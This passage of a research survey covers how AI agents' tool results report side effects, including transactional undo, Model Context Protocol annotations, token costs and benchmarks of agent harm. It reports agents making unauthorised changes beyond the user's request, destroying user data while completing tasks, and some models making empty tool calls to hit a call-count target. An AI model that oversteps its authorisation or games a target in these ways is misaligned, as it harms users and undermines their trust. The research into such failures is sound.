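Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, extend undo to bookings, database records and emails. Their system groups an agent's tool calls into a transaction, much as a database does with statements, and treats each call according to whether something can reverse it. In their example, an agent books a holiday:

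1. It reserves a hotel, a flight and a car. These calls go through immediately, because Atomix can cancel the reservations later.
2. It sends a confirmation email. Atomix holds the email back and tells the agent that it is in the queue.
3. If every step succeeds, Atomix accepts the reservations as final and sends the email.
4. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

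Cancelling the room doesn't fully undo the booking, since the hotel may charge a fee and other customers may have seen the room as taken. The message about the queue also needs careful wording, because an agent that mistakes it for a confirmation might tell the user that the email has been sent.

The researchers tested the queue with 500 emails that should not have gone out because the surrounding task had failed or been abandoned.

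| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Cancel earlier steps after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and repeat the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Checkpoints did badly because restoring the agent's state doesn't recall an email, and repeating the steps can send it again. Two older transaction methods also sent no unwanted emails, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on the label a developer gives each tool.

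For general recovery, Atomix was no better than checkpoints. On customer service tasks with GPT-4.1, where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, it completed 17 of 30 tasks without leftovers or duplicates, compared with 16 for checkpoints. Most other methods completed almost none.

Mohammadi and colleagues' Atomix also doesn't check whether an email is right. If the agent writes to the wrong customer and every step succeeds, Atomix sends the email. Developers can add their own check before the transaction becomes final, and this would be a good point to show the agent or the user a list of everything about to happen, as in the plan-and-apply designs described earlier.

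### Effects that no checkpoint reverses

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a previous state exactly: a full record of that state exists, the agent or user can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A deleted project file can meet all three if the tool saved a copy. A sent email fails the third condition even if the sender can delete it from the server. A leaked password fails it too, and replacing the password limits the damage but doesn't undo the leak.

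They also sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. They put 333 in the class for tools that only read information, and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts written with AI help. One of the researchers, also using AI, reviewed 148 of them and left only 75 unchanged. Most of the changes moved tools to less reversible classes, so the draft labels may well overstate how reversible the tools are.

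Microsoft's *AI features cheat sheet* reminds VS Code users that stopping the agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. For a deployment or a changed customer record, Microsoft refers them to the recovery functions of the affected service. These are much easier to use if the original tool result included the identifiers and recipients.

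## Protocol rules, design guidance and the pressure to keep output short

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting tools to agents, lets a tool return identifiers, recipients and lists of changes but doesn't require any of them. A developer offers tools through a program called a server, which applications such as Claude Code, VS Code and Cursor can connect to, according to Model Context Protocol. One developer's decision about what a tool reports can therefore affect agents from several companies.

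### Four hints about what a tool might do

In the latest Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, a tool's definition includes a name, a description and an input schema. It can also include annotations that describe how the tool behaves (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The table gives each annotation's meaning and default from *mcp_types*, part of the protocol's official Python library, and examples of use from a March post by Model Context Protocol (2026).

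| Annotation | Meaning if true | If missing, assume | What an application might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may do more than add things | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside systems, such as the web | True | Treat the output with suspicion |

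All four are only hints from the tool's author. A tool labeled read-only can still delete files, so the specification requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The defaults are cautious, but the March post says that applications vary in how strictly they follow them and that none yet shows annotations in its approval prompts.

An annotation describes a tool in general, not what a particular call changed. In the customer example, the deletion tool has the same `destructiveHint` whether it deletes no customers, 40 customers, or 40 customers and 1,312 orders.

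An accurate hint can still mislead. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additions, so a tool that sends emails could reasonably have `destructiveHint` set to false, even though nobody can take an email back. Deleting a file is idempotent because a second attempt deletes nothing more, but that doesn't help if the first attempt deleted the wrong file. `idempotentHint` also doesn't show whether a tool accepts idempotency keys.

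People and models don't always agree on what counts as destructive either. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, ran all 128 functions of the simulated services that Kraishan also used and compared each service's state before and after. Of these functions, 49 changed something. Two people and two language models then judged which of the 49 were destructive, using a broader definition than MCP's that included messages and payments. All four agreed on 38. Both models labeled overwriting a file destructive, for example, but neither person did.

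Kovalenko and Redchych also tested whether hints make models more careful. They added the hints to the functions' descriptions and gave eight models the same 800 conversations with and without them. The hints made no measurable difference to accuracy. Destructive calls that the task didn't need became slightly less common with three models and more common with five. With Claude Haiku 5.5, they fell from 201 to 193. The other seven models were small, and none of them were told to use the hints, so the result might differ with a stronger model or an explicit instruction. For now, the hints seem more useful to an application's ordinary code, which can ask for confirmation whenever it finds a particular hint.

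### What a tool result must contain

An MCP tool result contains content, usually text, and an error flag called `isError`, which is false unless the server sets it. If the tool itself fails, for instance because a departure date is in the past, the server should set the flag and explain the problem, and the application should pass this on to the model. Malformed requests and calls to unknown tools produce a separate kind of error, which the application may pass on but doesn't have to.

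A tool can also return structured content, which is data that a program can read, and publish an output schema that defines its fields. The schema is optional, but a server that publishes one must return results that match it. A developer could use this to make an effect summary compulsory for a particular tool. The schema for the customer deletion might, in simplified form, look like this:

```
customers_deleted: number, required
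orders_deleted:    number, required
list_of_ids:       text, required
```

An application could then reject any result that left out the number of orders. But it can only check the result's form, so a tool that never counted the orders could return 0 and pass.

No version of MCP covered by the Python library calls for tools to report their effects. The definition of a result has fields for content, structured content, the error flag and whether the call is complete, but none for the call's effects. That may change, because a working group with members from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic is discussing annotations, and its Model Context Protocol charter includes the question of whether results should have them too.

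In the July 2026 version, a server can return a request for more input before it completes a call. The application puts the request to the user, then repeats the call with the answer. In the specification's example, the server requests a GitHub username, but a deletion tool could use the same mechanism to show "This will also delete 1,312 orders. Continue?" If the application passes that question to a person, the agent can't approve its own preview.

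In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examine what else a tool needs to reveal. They describe eight ways a series of calls can leave outside systems in the wrong state, and derive the capabilities that would prevent each one. For example, an agent whose payment call times out might issue a refund to be safe. If the payment never went through, the agent has given money away. To prevent this, the tool needs a way to look up the payment's outcome, or a refund function that checks it first. MCP's annotations can't fully express any of the capabilities they list.

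### Advice for people who write tools

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, from September 2025, gives more detailed advice. Anthropic developed most of it by having Claude Code repeatedly improve the company's internal tools, and it used separate test tasks to check that the improvements carried over. On tool results, it recommends that developers:

- return only information that is likely to matter for the agent's next step, and prefer names to long technical identifiers
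- offer a concise and a detailed format, so that the agent can choose
- limit length with pages, filters or truncation (Claude Code's default limit is 25,000 tokens)
- tell the agent how to proceed when a result is cut short, for example with a narrower search
- write error messages that explain what to correct, instead of returning an opaque code

The advice to keep output short suits searches better than writes. In Anthropic's example, the concise version of a Slack result takes 72 tokens and the detailed one 206. Much of the difference comes from leaving out identifiers, which an agent may not need after reading a conversation. But after a deletion or a payment, those identifiers may be the only practical way to find out what the tool changed, so a concise format for a write should keep them, or at least save them where the agent can look them up.

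Anthropic also suggests combining steps, such as finding a free time and scheduling a meeting, in a single tool. This saves calls, but the agent no longer gets a result after each step, so the final result needs to include more information. Anthropic's guide mentions destructive changes only once, when it recommends MCP's annotations.

Gupta and colleagues at AWS, whose edit tool returns diffs, encourage models to check facts with tools instead of reasoning from assumptions. Claude responded well to a target such as 50 or more tool calls. Gemini and Grok often made empty calls to reach the target, and a general instruction to use tools as much as possible worked better for them.

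Many published tools lack the annotations and output schemas that MCP already supports. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools (18%) and output schemas on 234 (13%). *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found annotations on 41% of 2,766 tools in a random sample from MCP's registry. Developers mostly annotated either every tool on a server (72 servers) or none (122 servers). Trofimov and Novikov, who surveyed 98,291 tools on remote servers, describe the annotations as widely used, so the rate seems to depend on which servers researchers count. All these figures cover only what a tool declares in advance, and a fully annotated tool can still return only "done".

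### What a long result costs

A harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so the user pays for a long result repeatedly. In Kovalenko and Redchych's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 read about 68 tokens for each one it wrote. Model providers reduce this cost by caching text that hasn't changed since the previous step, and typically charge about a tenth of the normal price for it.

*TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) analysed 600 recorded sessions of coding agents and found that most tool results were short. The median was between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness, and 90% were no longer than about 1,250 tokens. The number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost (measured on a logarithmic scale), while the average length of a result explained 4%. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that agents could skip those steps and still complete their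 tasks.

An effect summary could save money by making a read-back unnecessary. Suppose a session already contains 40,000 tokens and has 50 steps left. An extra step for a read-back costs as much as 4,000 new tokens, because the model rereads the cached conversation at a tenth of the price. A 200-token summary costs 200 tokens when it first appears and the equivalent of 20 at each later step, or 1,200 in total.

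Reports of changes are also an obvious target for anyone trying to save tokens. In Kumar and Pandey's data, edits made up 30% of steps but produced 52% of the text that tools returned, an average of 787 tokens per edit.

### A list of 2,000 changed files

Very long results are rare, but a command that changes many files can easily produce one. Suppose an agent updates a large project and the tool lists every file it changed, in lines like this:

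```
Modified: packages/checkout/src/components/AddressForm.tsx
```

That is about 60 characters, or 15 tokens at an average of four characters per token. A list of 2,000 such lines takes 30,000 tokens, about the same as 100 to 250 median results in Kumar and Pandey's sessions. In a harness that allows 200,000 tokens, the list would take up 15% of the limit and push out earlier instructions and results sooner. Adding a 100-token diff for each file would exceed the limit.

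The list is also longer than Claude Code's default limit. If the harness keeps only the first 25,000 tokens, the agent gets 1,666 lines and loses 334. If the tool lists modified files first and deleted ones last, the lost lines will include all the deletions.

The table compares four shorter versions, assuming that the command deleted three files.

| Version | Approximate tokens | Main weakness |
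|---|---|---|
| Total and ten random lines | 165 | Only a 1.5% chance that a deleted file is among the ten |
| Counts by type, with deleted files named first | 50 | Important changes to other files remain hidden |
| First and last 5,000 tokens | 10,000 | Shows only a third of the lines |
| Total and the location of a full list | 25 | The agent has to decide to open it |

Cutting the middle out of long output suits test output but works badly for a list of files, because a file's position in the list is unrelated to its importance.

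Naming deletions first is usually sensible, but the hundreds of files a clean-up may intentionally delete could crowd out one wrongly overwritten document. A settings file reset to its defaults would also be listed only as modified, like the damage Claude accepted in two of the YoloFS tasks.

A combination avoids most of these problems:

```
2,000 files changed: 3 deleted, 9 created, 1,988 modified
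Deleted:  docs/guide.md, docs/api.md, data/regions.json
Created:  9 in dist/
Modified: 1,985 in packages/
          3 elsewhere: .env, package.json, tools/release.sh
Full list: .agent/changes-0412.txt
```

This takes fewer than 100 tokens. It names the deleted files and the few changes outside the main folder, so the agent might notice that the command had modified `.env`. The tool can produce it by counting and grouping, without knowing what the user asked for.

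A harness could instead have a cheaper model summarise the list. Kumar and Pandey's analysis shows that this saves money if

(*r* − *s*) × *c* × *n* > the cost of the summary,

where *r* is the length of the original, *s* the length of the summary, *c* the price of a cached token and *n* the number of remaining steps. In Kumar and Pandey's example prices, a million cached tokens cost $0.30 and a million input tokens for the cheaper model cost $0.15. Shortening the list from 30,000 to 1,500 tokens would save about $0.43 over 50 steps, while the cheaper model would read it for less than half a cent, plus the cost of writing the summary.

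Handing results to another model increased costs in half the settings Kumar and Pandey tested, because long results were rare and sometimes came too late in a session. Ordinary code is also safer than a model for handling a list of files, since a model might treat a deletion as unimportant and leave it out.

### Experiments with shorter results

Long results can also make models less accurate. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tested models on structured data that grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably handle long results better, but the gap between them shows that a model may miss the line that matters even when the list is complete.

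Removing results after the agent has read them seems to do little harm to coding performance. Kumar and Pandey discuss AgentDiet, a system in which a language model shortens tool results already in the conversation. In one test, its best version solved 60% of tasks at 65.2% of the original cost, while deleting the results solved 58% at 65.5%. *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (2026) cites Lindenbauer and colleagues, who similarly found that hiding tool results worked about as well as summarising them with a model, at half the cost.

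These scores measure only whether the agent completed its task, so they wouldn't fall if the agent lost its only record of a folder it had deleted. A harness that removes old results could keep their effect summaries, which are short if the tool has grouped the effects well.

Leaving the details in a separate report has a drawback too. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) found that reading a report on request can reduce agents' accuracy, even when the simulation has produced the answer. The agents answered questions by running a simulator that produced long reports. The harness either pasted the report into the tool result or gave the agent a table of contents from which it could open the parts it wanted. The researchers checked whether each agent had computed the right answer, whether the answer had appeared in a tool result it received, and whether it then gave that answer.

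Those agents had a question and knew roughly what to look for, but an agent that has just run a formatter doesn't know to look for deletions. A tool should therefore report deletions in the result itself and leave only routine changes for the full list.

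## How much detection depends on the tool and how much on the model

A tool result that reports a deletion only helps if the model recognises that something is wrong. To separate the tool's contribution from the model's, researchers would have to test every version of the report with every model, so that they could vary one while keeping the other fixed.

### Why an experiment has to vary both

The tool largely determines the first two steps from an effect to its detection (observing and reporting the effect), and the model the last two (registering it and judging it to be unwanted). Suppose a poor tool reports 10% of side effects and a good tool 90%, while a weaker model recognises half of the reported ones as mistakes and a stronger model 80%. Multiplying these invented figures gives the share of side effects that each combination detects:

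| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Poor tool | 5% | 8% |
| Good tool | 45% | 72% |

Switching to the stronger model raises detection by three percentage points with the poor tool and by 27 with the good one. A researcher who tested only the poor tool would conclude that the choice of model hardly matters. No fixed split, such as "70% tool, 30% model", therefore applies in general. In Li's analysis of duplicate writes, the model's share also depended heavily on the type of fault.

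The roles of the tool and the model also overlap. A tool can make side effects easier for the model to judge by showing old values next to new ones, and a model can compensate for a poor tool by inspecting the files itself.

A good experiment would give several models the same commands, some harmful and some harmless, with at least three kinds of tool result: the ordinary output, a list of changed files, and a list with diffs. All agents would have the same undo function. The researchers would record how often each agent reversed or mentioned the damage, and how often it raised a false alarm. The experiment would need about 150 separate tasks per condition, compared with the 11 tasks in the YoloFS experiment, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between detection rates of 60% and 75%. It would need somewhat fewer if all conditions used the same tasks.

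### What existing studies vary and measure

No published experiment seems to do all of this for side effects. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) changes an agent's tools but not the agent. *Aegis* (Song, Jayarajan and colleagues, 2025) likewise changes the agents' environment. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) and *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compare models that have identical tools. The table lists these studies with some from earlier sections.

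| Study | Tools | Models | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues (YoloFS) | With and without change summaries and undo | One | Whether the agent reversed damage |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Original and edited | One, then five | Task success |
| Song and colleagues | Original and improved environment | Several | Task success |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Identical | 11 | Unauthorised changes |
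| Chen and colleagues | Identical | Four | Task success and harm |
| Kovalenko and Redchych | With and without hints in the descriptions | Eight | Task success and unrequested destructive calls |
| Kraishan | Correct results, wrong results and errors | Six | Whether the agent treated the result as a problem |
| Li | With and without idempotency keys on every write | Four | Duplicate writes |

Only Zhong et al. and Kraishan come close to measuring detection. Zhong et al. tested YoloFS with a single model. Kraishan tested several models with several kinds of result, but the faults were not side effects.

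Task success and harm are useful measures, but neither indicates whether an agent noticed any side effects. An agent may have nothing to detect because it was careful and caused no side effects, or it may complete its task without discovering the damage it caused.

### Editing what tools return

The experiment by Ravichandran and colleagues, most of it on customer service tasks, used one agent to improve another agent's tools:

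1. A customer service agent running GPT-4.1 attempted a set of training tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench, one of the benchmarks in the Gecko experiments.
2. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 received records of these attempts, their scores and the tools' source code.
3. The coding agent looked for recurring failures. It then edited the tools' descriptions, which a model reads before a call, and their code, which determines what the model gets back.
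4. GPT-4.1 attempted a separate set of tasks 30 times each, with the original tools and with the edited ones.

In a second version of the experiment, the coding agent could edit only the descriptions. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Tasks | Original tools | Edited descriptions | Edited descriptions and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.17% | 51.33% | 59.17% |
| Retail | 77.00% | 74.08% | 74.67% |
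| Telecom | 29.50% | 31.17% | 36.75% |

Only the 7.25-point gain on the Telecom tasks was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.4 points). The gain on the Airline tasks was almost as large, but it varied so much between tasks that it could be due to chance.

Some edits added the kind of information an effect summary contains. For example, when the agent switched roaming on or off, the edited Telecom tool returned the previous setting as well as the new one. Other edits did simple calculations for the model. In one Airline task, a customer demanded a full refund and claimed to have made the booking 10 hours earlier. The original lookup returned the booking date, 2 May, and the agent's instructions contained the current date, 15 May, but the agent still accepted the claim, cancelled the booking and issued the refund. When the edited lookup also returned the number of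 hours since booking, 320.95, and a field showing that the booking was outside the 24-hour refund period, the agent refused.

Both agents had enough information to reject the claim, so the edited tool helped by making the relevant comparison for the model. The improvement came before the cancellation, when it could still prevent harm, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 would have noticed the mistake afterwards.

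### Why the Telecom gain is hard to interpret

A difference in prompts confounds the comparison with edited descriptions. The coding agent that could edit both code and descriptions had excerpts from the earlier attempts in its prompt. The agent limited to descriptions did not, though it could open the same records in a folder. This could matter, because a coding agent with no access to the records raised Telecom success only to 30.42%, even though it could edit the code.

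Two other coding agents had the records only in a folder and could edit everything. The tools edited by GPT-5.6 Sol raised Telecom success to 47.58%, and those edited by Kimi K3 raised it to 38.42%, so a large gain is possible without excerpts in the prompt. But Ravichandran and colleagues report no descriptions-only version for these two models, so the confound remains.

Second, because the coding agent could edit the code, it was able to add a Telecom tool that finds a customer's phone line from the number. Some of the gain probably comes from this tool rather than from more informative results.

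The Retail tasks suggest a limit to what better tools can do. No edited set of Retail tools significantly changed the success rate. One competing method left the tools unchanged, but the score still fell by 0.92 points when the researchers reran the tasks, so small declines are probably noise. A language model examined 24 failed attempts from each domain and attributed most Retail failures to faulty reasoning by an agent that already had the information it needed. It estimated that changes to tool code could have addressed failures in 3.1% of Retail attempts and 8.9% of Telecom attempts. These estimates are rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol's edits later raised Telecom success by 18 points.

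In another test, closer to a crossed experiment, the coding agent edited the tools using records from five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4.1 mini, and the same five models then tried both the original and edited tools. Average success rose from 58.00% to 59.67% on Airline tasks and from 73.83% to 76.42% on Retail tasks, but fell from 41.42% to 40.67% on Telecom tasks. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the published averages don't show whether weaker models benefited more than stronger ones.

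Song and colleagues report a more consistent benefit. They classified failures in the interaction between agents and their environments, then designed improvements by hand, including better observability and moving some computation from the agent to the environment. These changes substantially raised success rates across various tasks and models. This supports improving tools in general, but the result is still about completing tasks rather than detecting side effects.

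### Eleven models with the same tools

*Task Success Is Not Enough* introduces SABench, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user's request authorises. A program checks every successful change the agent makes against this list, so the scoring doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

All 11 models received the same instructions, data and tools. They made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The table shows five of the models.

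| Model | Goal achieved | Unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |

The highest rate of unauthorised changes is 4.7 times the lowest, so the choice of model matters when the tools are the same. Some of the difference reflects how readily a model asks questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, but it also asked unnecessary questions most often, in 17.3% of the tasks with a clear request. The rates also depend on how strictly the benchmark defines authorisation. Counting only changes visible to outsiders halves the overall rate to 7.6%, although large differences between models remain.

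The agents made these changes through explicit calls. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's complaint about a technical fault. Four of the 11 models sent the reply and also added a comment to a linked internal ticket. Those models would have learned nothing new from the result "comment added to ticket", because they had just written the comment.

More than half of the runs with an unauthorised change (192 of 337) involved an ambiguous request, where the agent should have asked a question first. If a user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" to a colleague and there are two such emails, a confirmation that the agent forwarded one of them doesn't reveal the mistake. A search result that listed both might have helped.

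Fuller reports would be more useful for some of the other mistakes. An agent that cancels a whole series of meetings instead of one would benefit from a result such as "12 meetings cancelled". An agent that replies to the wrong person could notice the name in the result, but only after sending the email. SABench doesn't test such reports, so the share of mistakes they would reveal is unknown.

### Instructions to confirm or preview

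The researchers also tested two instructions to the agent on 115 of the tasks, keeping the tools the same. The first was to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. The second was to list all intended changes before making them. Each cell shows the rate of unauthorised changes, with the share of goals achieved in brackets.

| Model | No extra instruction | Ask first | List changes first |
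|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% (95.7%) | 5.2% (79.1%) | 13.0% (91.3%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% (93.9%) | 12.2% (80.0%) | 20.0% (87.0%) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% (97.4%) | 7.0% (84.3%) | 13.0% (95.7%) |

Asking first reduced unauthorised changes by more than half for each model, but goal completion fell by 13 to 17 points. Part of that drop probably occurred because no simulated user answered the agents' questions. Listing the changes first lowered goal completion less, but the reduction in unauthorised changes was statistically significant only for Qwen.

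The instruction to ask first made a bigger difference than the choice among these three models, whose original rates were within seven points of one another. An estimate of the model's contribution based on SABench would therefore depend on the system prompt as well as the tools.

Like SABER's confirmations, the list describes the agent's intended calls, not their effects. It can still remind the agent that a comment on a ticket goes beyond the request.

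### Harmful effects of successful work

Chen and colleagues tested newer models on shell tasks and found much higher rates of harm, mainly because they had selected tasks that cause it. They started with ordinary scripting tasks and had a language model change the wording slightly, such as by leaving out a detail or giving the agent more discretion. The same model wrote a test for a particular kind of harm. The researchers kept a task if one of four weaker agents completed it and caused that harm, then chose the 150 that two judge models rated highest.

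In one task, the user wants a script that appends `file2.txt` to `file1.txt` and renumbers the lines. Running the script again shouldn't append the same text again. The agent's script meets this requirement by emptying `file2.txt` after the first run. The merged file is correct, but the user has lost the contents of `file2.txt`.

| Model | Task completed | Completed with the harm | Completed without it |
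|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

The 58.2% figure does not estimate how often these models cause harm in ordinary work. The harm tests are also imperfect: human reviewers accepted 21 of 25 sampled tasks as valid, which suggests that some of the rest penalise reasonable behaviour. Still, the results show that models can complete nearly all their tasks while frequently causing damage.

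Kovalenko and Redchych found a smaller version of this gap when they rescored a popular function-calling benchmark. On its 200 basic conversations, the small open model Llama-xLAM-2-8B succeeded in 77.0% under the official rules. When they also counted any conversation with an unrequested destructive call or a duplicate write as a failure, its score fell to 62.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score fell only from 71.5% to 69.0%, which put it ahead.

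The tests also included a scripted user who could approve or refuse proposed actions. Across the benchmark's four categories, 712 conversations required a destructive call. No model completed more than six of these conversations while getting approval for every destructive call and making no unrequested ones. Most of the models' questions were requests for clarification rather than permission.

Neither study measures whether agents notice the harm. Chen and colleagues inspect the files after the agent finishes, while Kovalenko and Redchych count the calls it makes. An agent that told the user "I emptied `file2.txt`, so restore it if you need it" would get the same harm score as one that never mentioned the file.

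### Feedback that agents received but didn't use

The survey by Bin and colleagues includes a measure that relates more to the model's role in detection. They ran one agent, mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on four benchmarks and identified moments when the terminal had returned usable feedback. A language model then judged whether the agent used that feedback helpfully.

| Benchmark | Helpful use of feedback | Check near the end of the session |
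|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1% | 29.5% |
| SetupBench | 80.2% | 36.6% |
| LongCLI-Bench | 76.4% | 23.8% |
| BashArena | 76.3% | 66.2% |

By this measure, the agent failed to use the feedback helpfully about 18% to 24% of the time. The information was already in its context, so a tool that only reported more would not have solved the problem. However, the judge was the same model as the agent and may have shared its blind spots. Feedback in these sessions also covers much more than side effects, and an agent that uses a compiler error well may still overlook a deleted document.

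Bin and colleagues also compared three complete agent systems, running each with two versions of DeepSeek-V4. On a set of 80 coding tasks, the systems' success rates differed by up to 21.25 percentage points with the same model, while switching models changed a system's rate by at most 2.5 points. On another set of 300 tasks, the systems differed by at most seven points. The comparison shows that the software around a model can greatly affect task completion. It doesn't isolate the effect of tool results, because the systems differ in their prompts, tools and handling of context, and it covers only two closely related models.

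### Where the failures occur

The four steps from an effect to its detection help explain why these studies seem to disagree. In SABench and in tasks like the one with `file2.txt`, the agent makes the change deliberately. It usually already has the information a report would provide, so the problem is its judgement that the user would approve. But when the formatter deleted documentation, the agent had no reason to expect the deletion and learned of it only from the summary.

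In a Telecom task from the experiment by Ravichandran and colleagues, the agent missed information that the tool had reported correctly. A customer had used up the data on one of three phone lines. The agent looked up the first line and received its phone number, which differed from the customer's by one digit. It overlooked the mismatch, turned on roaming for the wrong line, and concluded that the customer still had data left. With the new lookup tool, the agent went directly to the right line, so a better tool prevented a mistake that the model should have been able to catch.

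A failure in the model's part of the process therefore doesn't always require a better model. The tool can sometimes remove the comparison that the model gets wrong, as it also did in the refund case, but its developer needs to know which comparison matters. An airline can build its 24-hour rule into a lookup, whereas a general-purpose shell has no rule for deciding whether a user still needs `file2.txt`.

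### Will stronger models check for themselves?

A careful enough model might inspect files and records without being prompted, which would make effect summaries less valuable. There is some evidence of a trend in this direction. Claude Opus 5 caused less harm than Opus 4.8 on the same shell tasks. After a timeout in Li's experiment, the frontier models usually checked what had happened, while weaker models did so less reliably.

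But a timeout is an explicit warning. An agent that receives "Formatting complete" has much less reason to look further. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, unmodified Claude Code usually didn't look further after such messages. In the sessions that Bin and colleagues analysed, most tasks on three of the four benchmarks had no detectable check near the end. DeepSeek-V4-Flash may be less careful than the strongest models, but the measure is also broad, since it counts any verification and not just a search for side effects.

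Inspection has a practical limit too, because an agent can't recognise a missing file without a record of what was there before. A harness can save that record before every command, whereas an agent would have to anticipate which folders to check.

A simple formula shows how the benefit of a full report depends on the agent's own checks. Let *r* be the chance that the existing tool result contains a side effect, *i* the chance that the agent finds an unreported one by itself, and *q* the chance that it then recognises the effect as unwanted. The detection rate is

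*q* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *i*).

A report that always included the effect would raise the detection rate to *q*, a gain of *q*(1 − *r*)(1 − *i*). With invented values of 0.8 for *q* and 0.1 for *r*, the gain is about 58 percentage points if the agent finds 20% of unreported effects (*i* = 0.2), but only seven if it finds 90%. In the 90% case, the main advantage of a summary might be that it takes less work than an extra search after every command.

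### Do fuller reports only shift the failure to judgement?

An agent may read a complete report and still accept the damage. Claude did so in three of the 11 YoloFS tasks, but in the other eight it recognised the problem and reversed the damage. With fuller reports, therefore, only some of the failures remained, and those were failures of judgement.

The objection is stronger when the agent intended the side effect. An agent that empties `file2.txt` to prevent duplicate lines would probably read "`file2.txt` emptied" as confirmation that its script worked. In that case, a clearer instruction, a question to the user or a better model may help more than a longer tool result.

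Even then, a report lets someone else correct the agent's judgement. A user can object to an emptied file if the final message lists it, and ordinary code can stop an agent from finishing when a file outside the requested set has been emptied. The harm tests by Chen and colleagues also catch damage that the agent's own judgement allowed. Whoever wrote each test knew which harm to look for, but a harness would need more general rules and would sometimes stop an agent that had emptied a file for a good reason.
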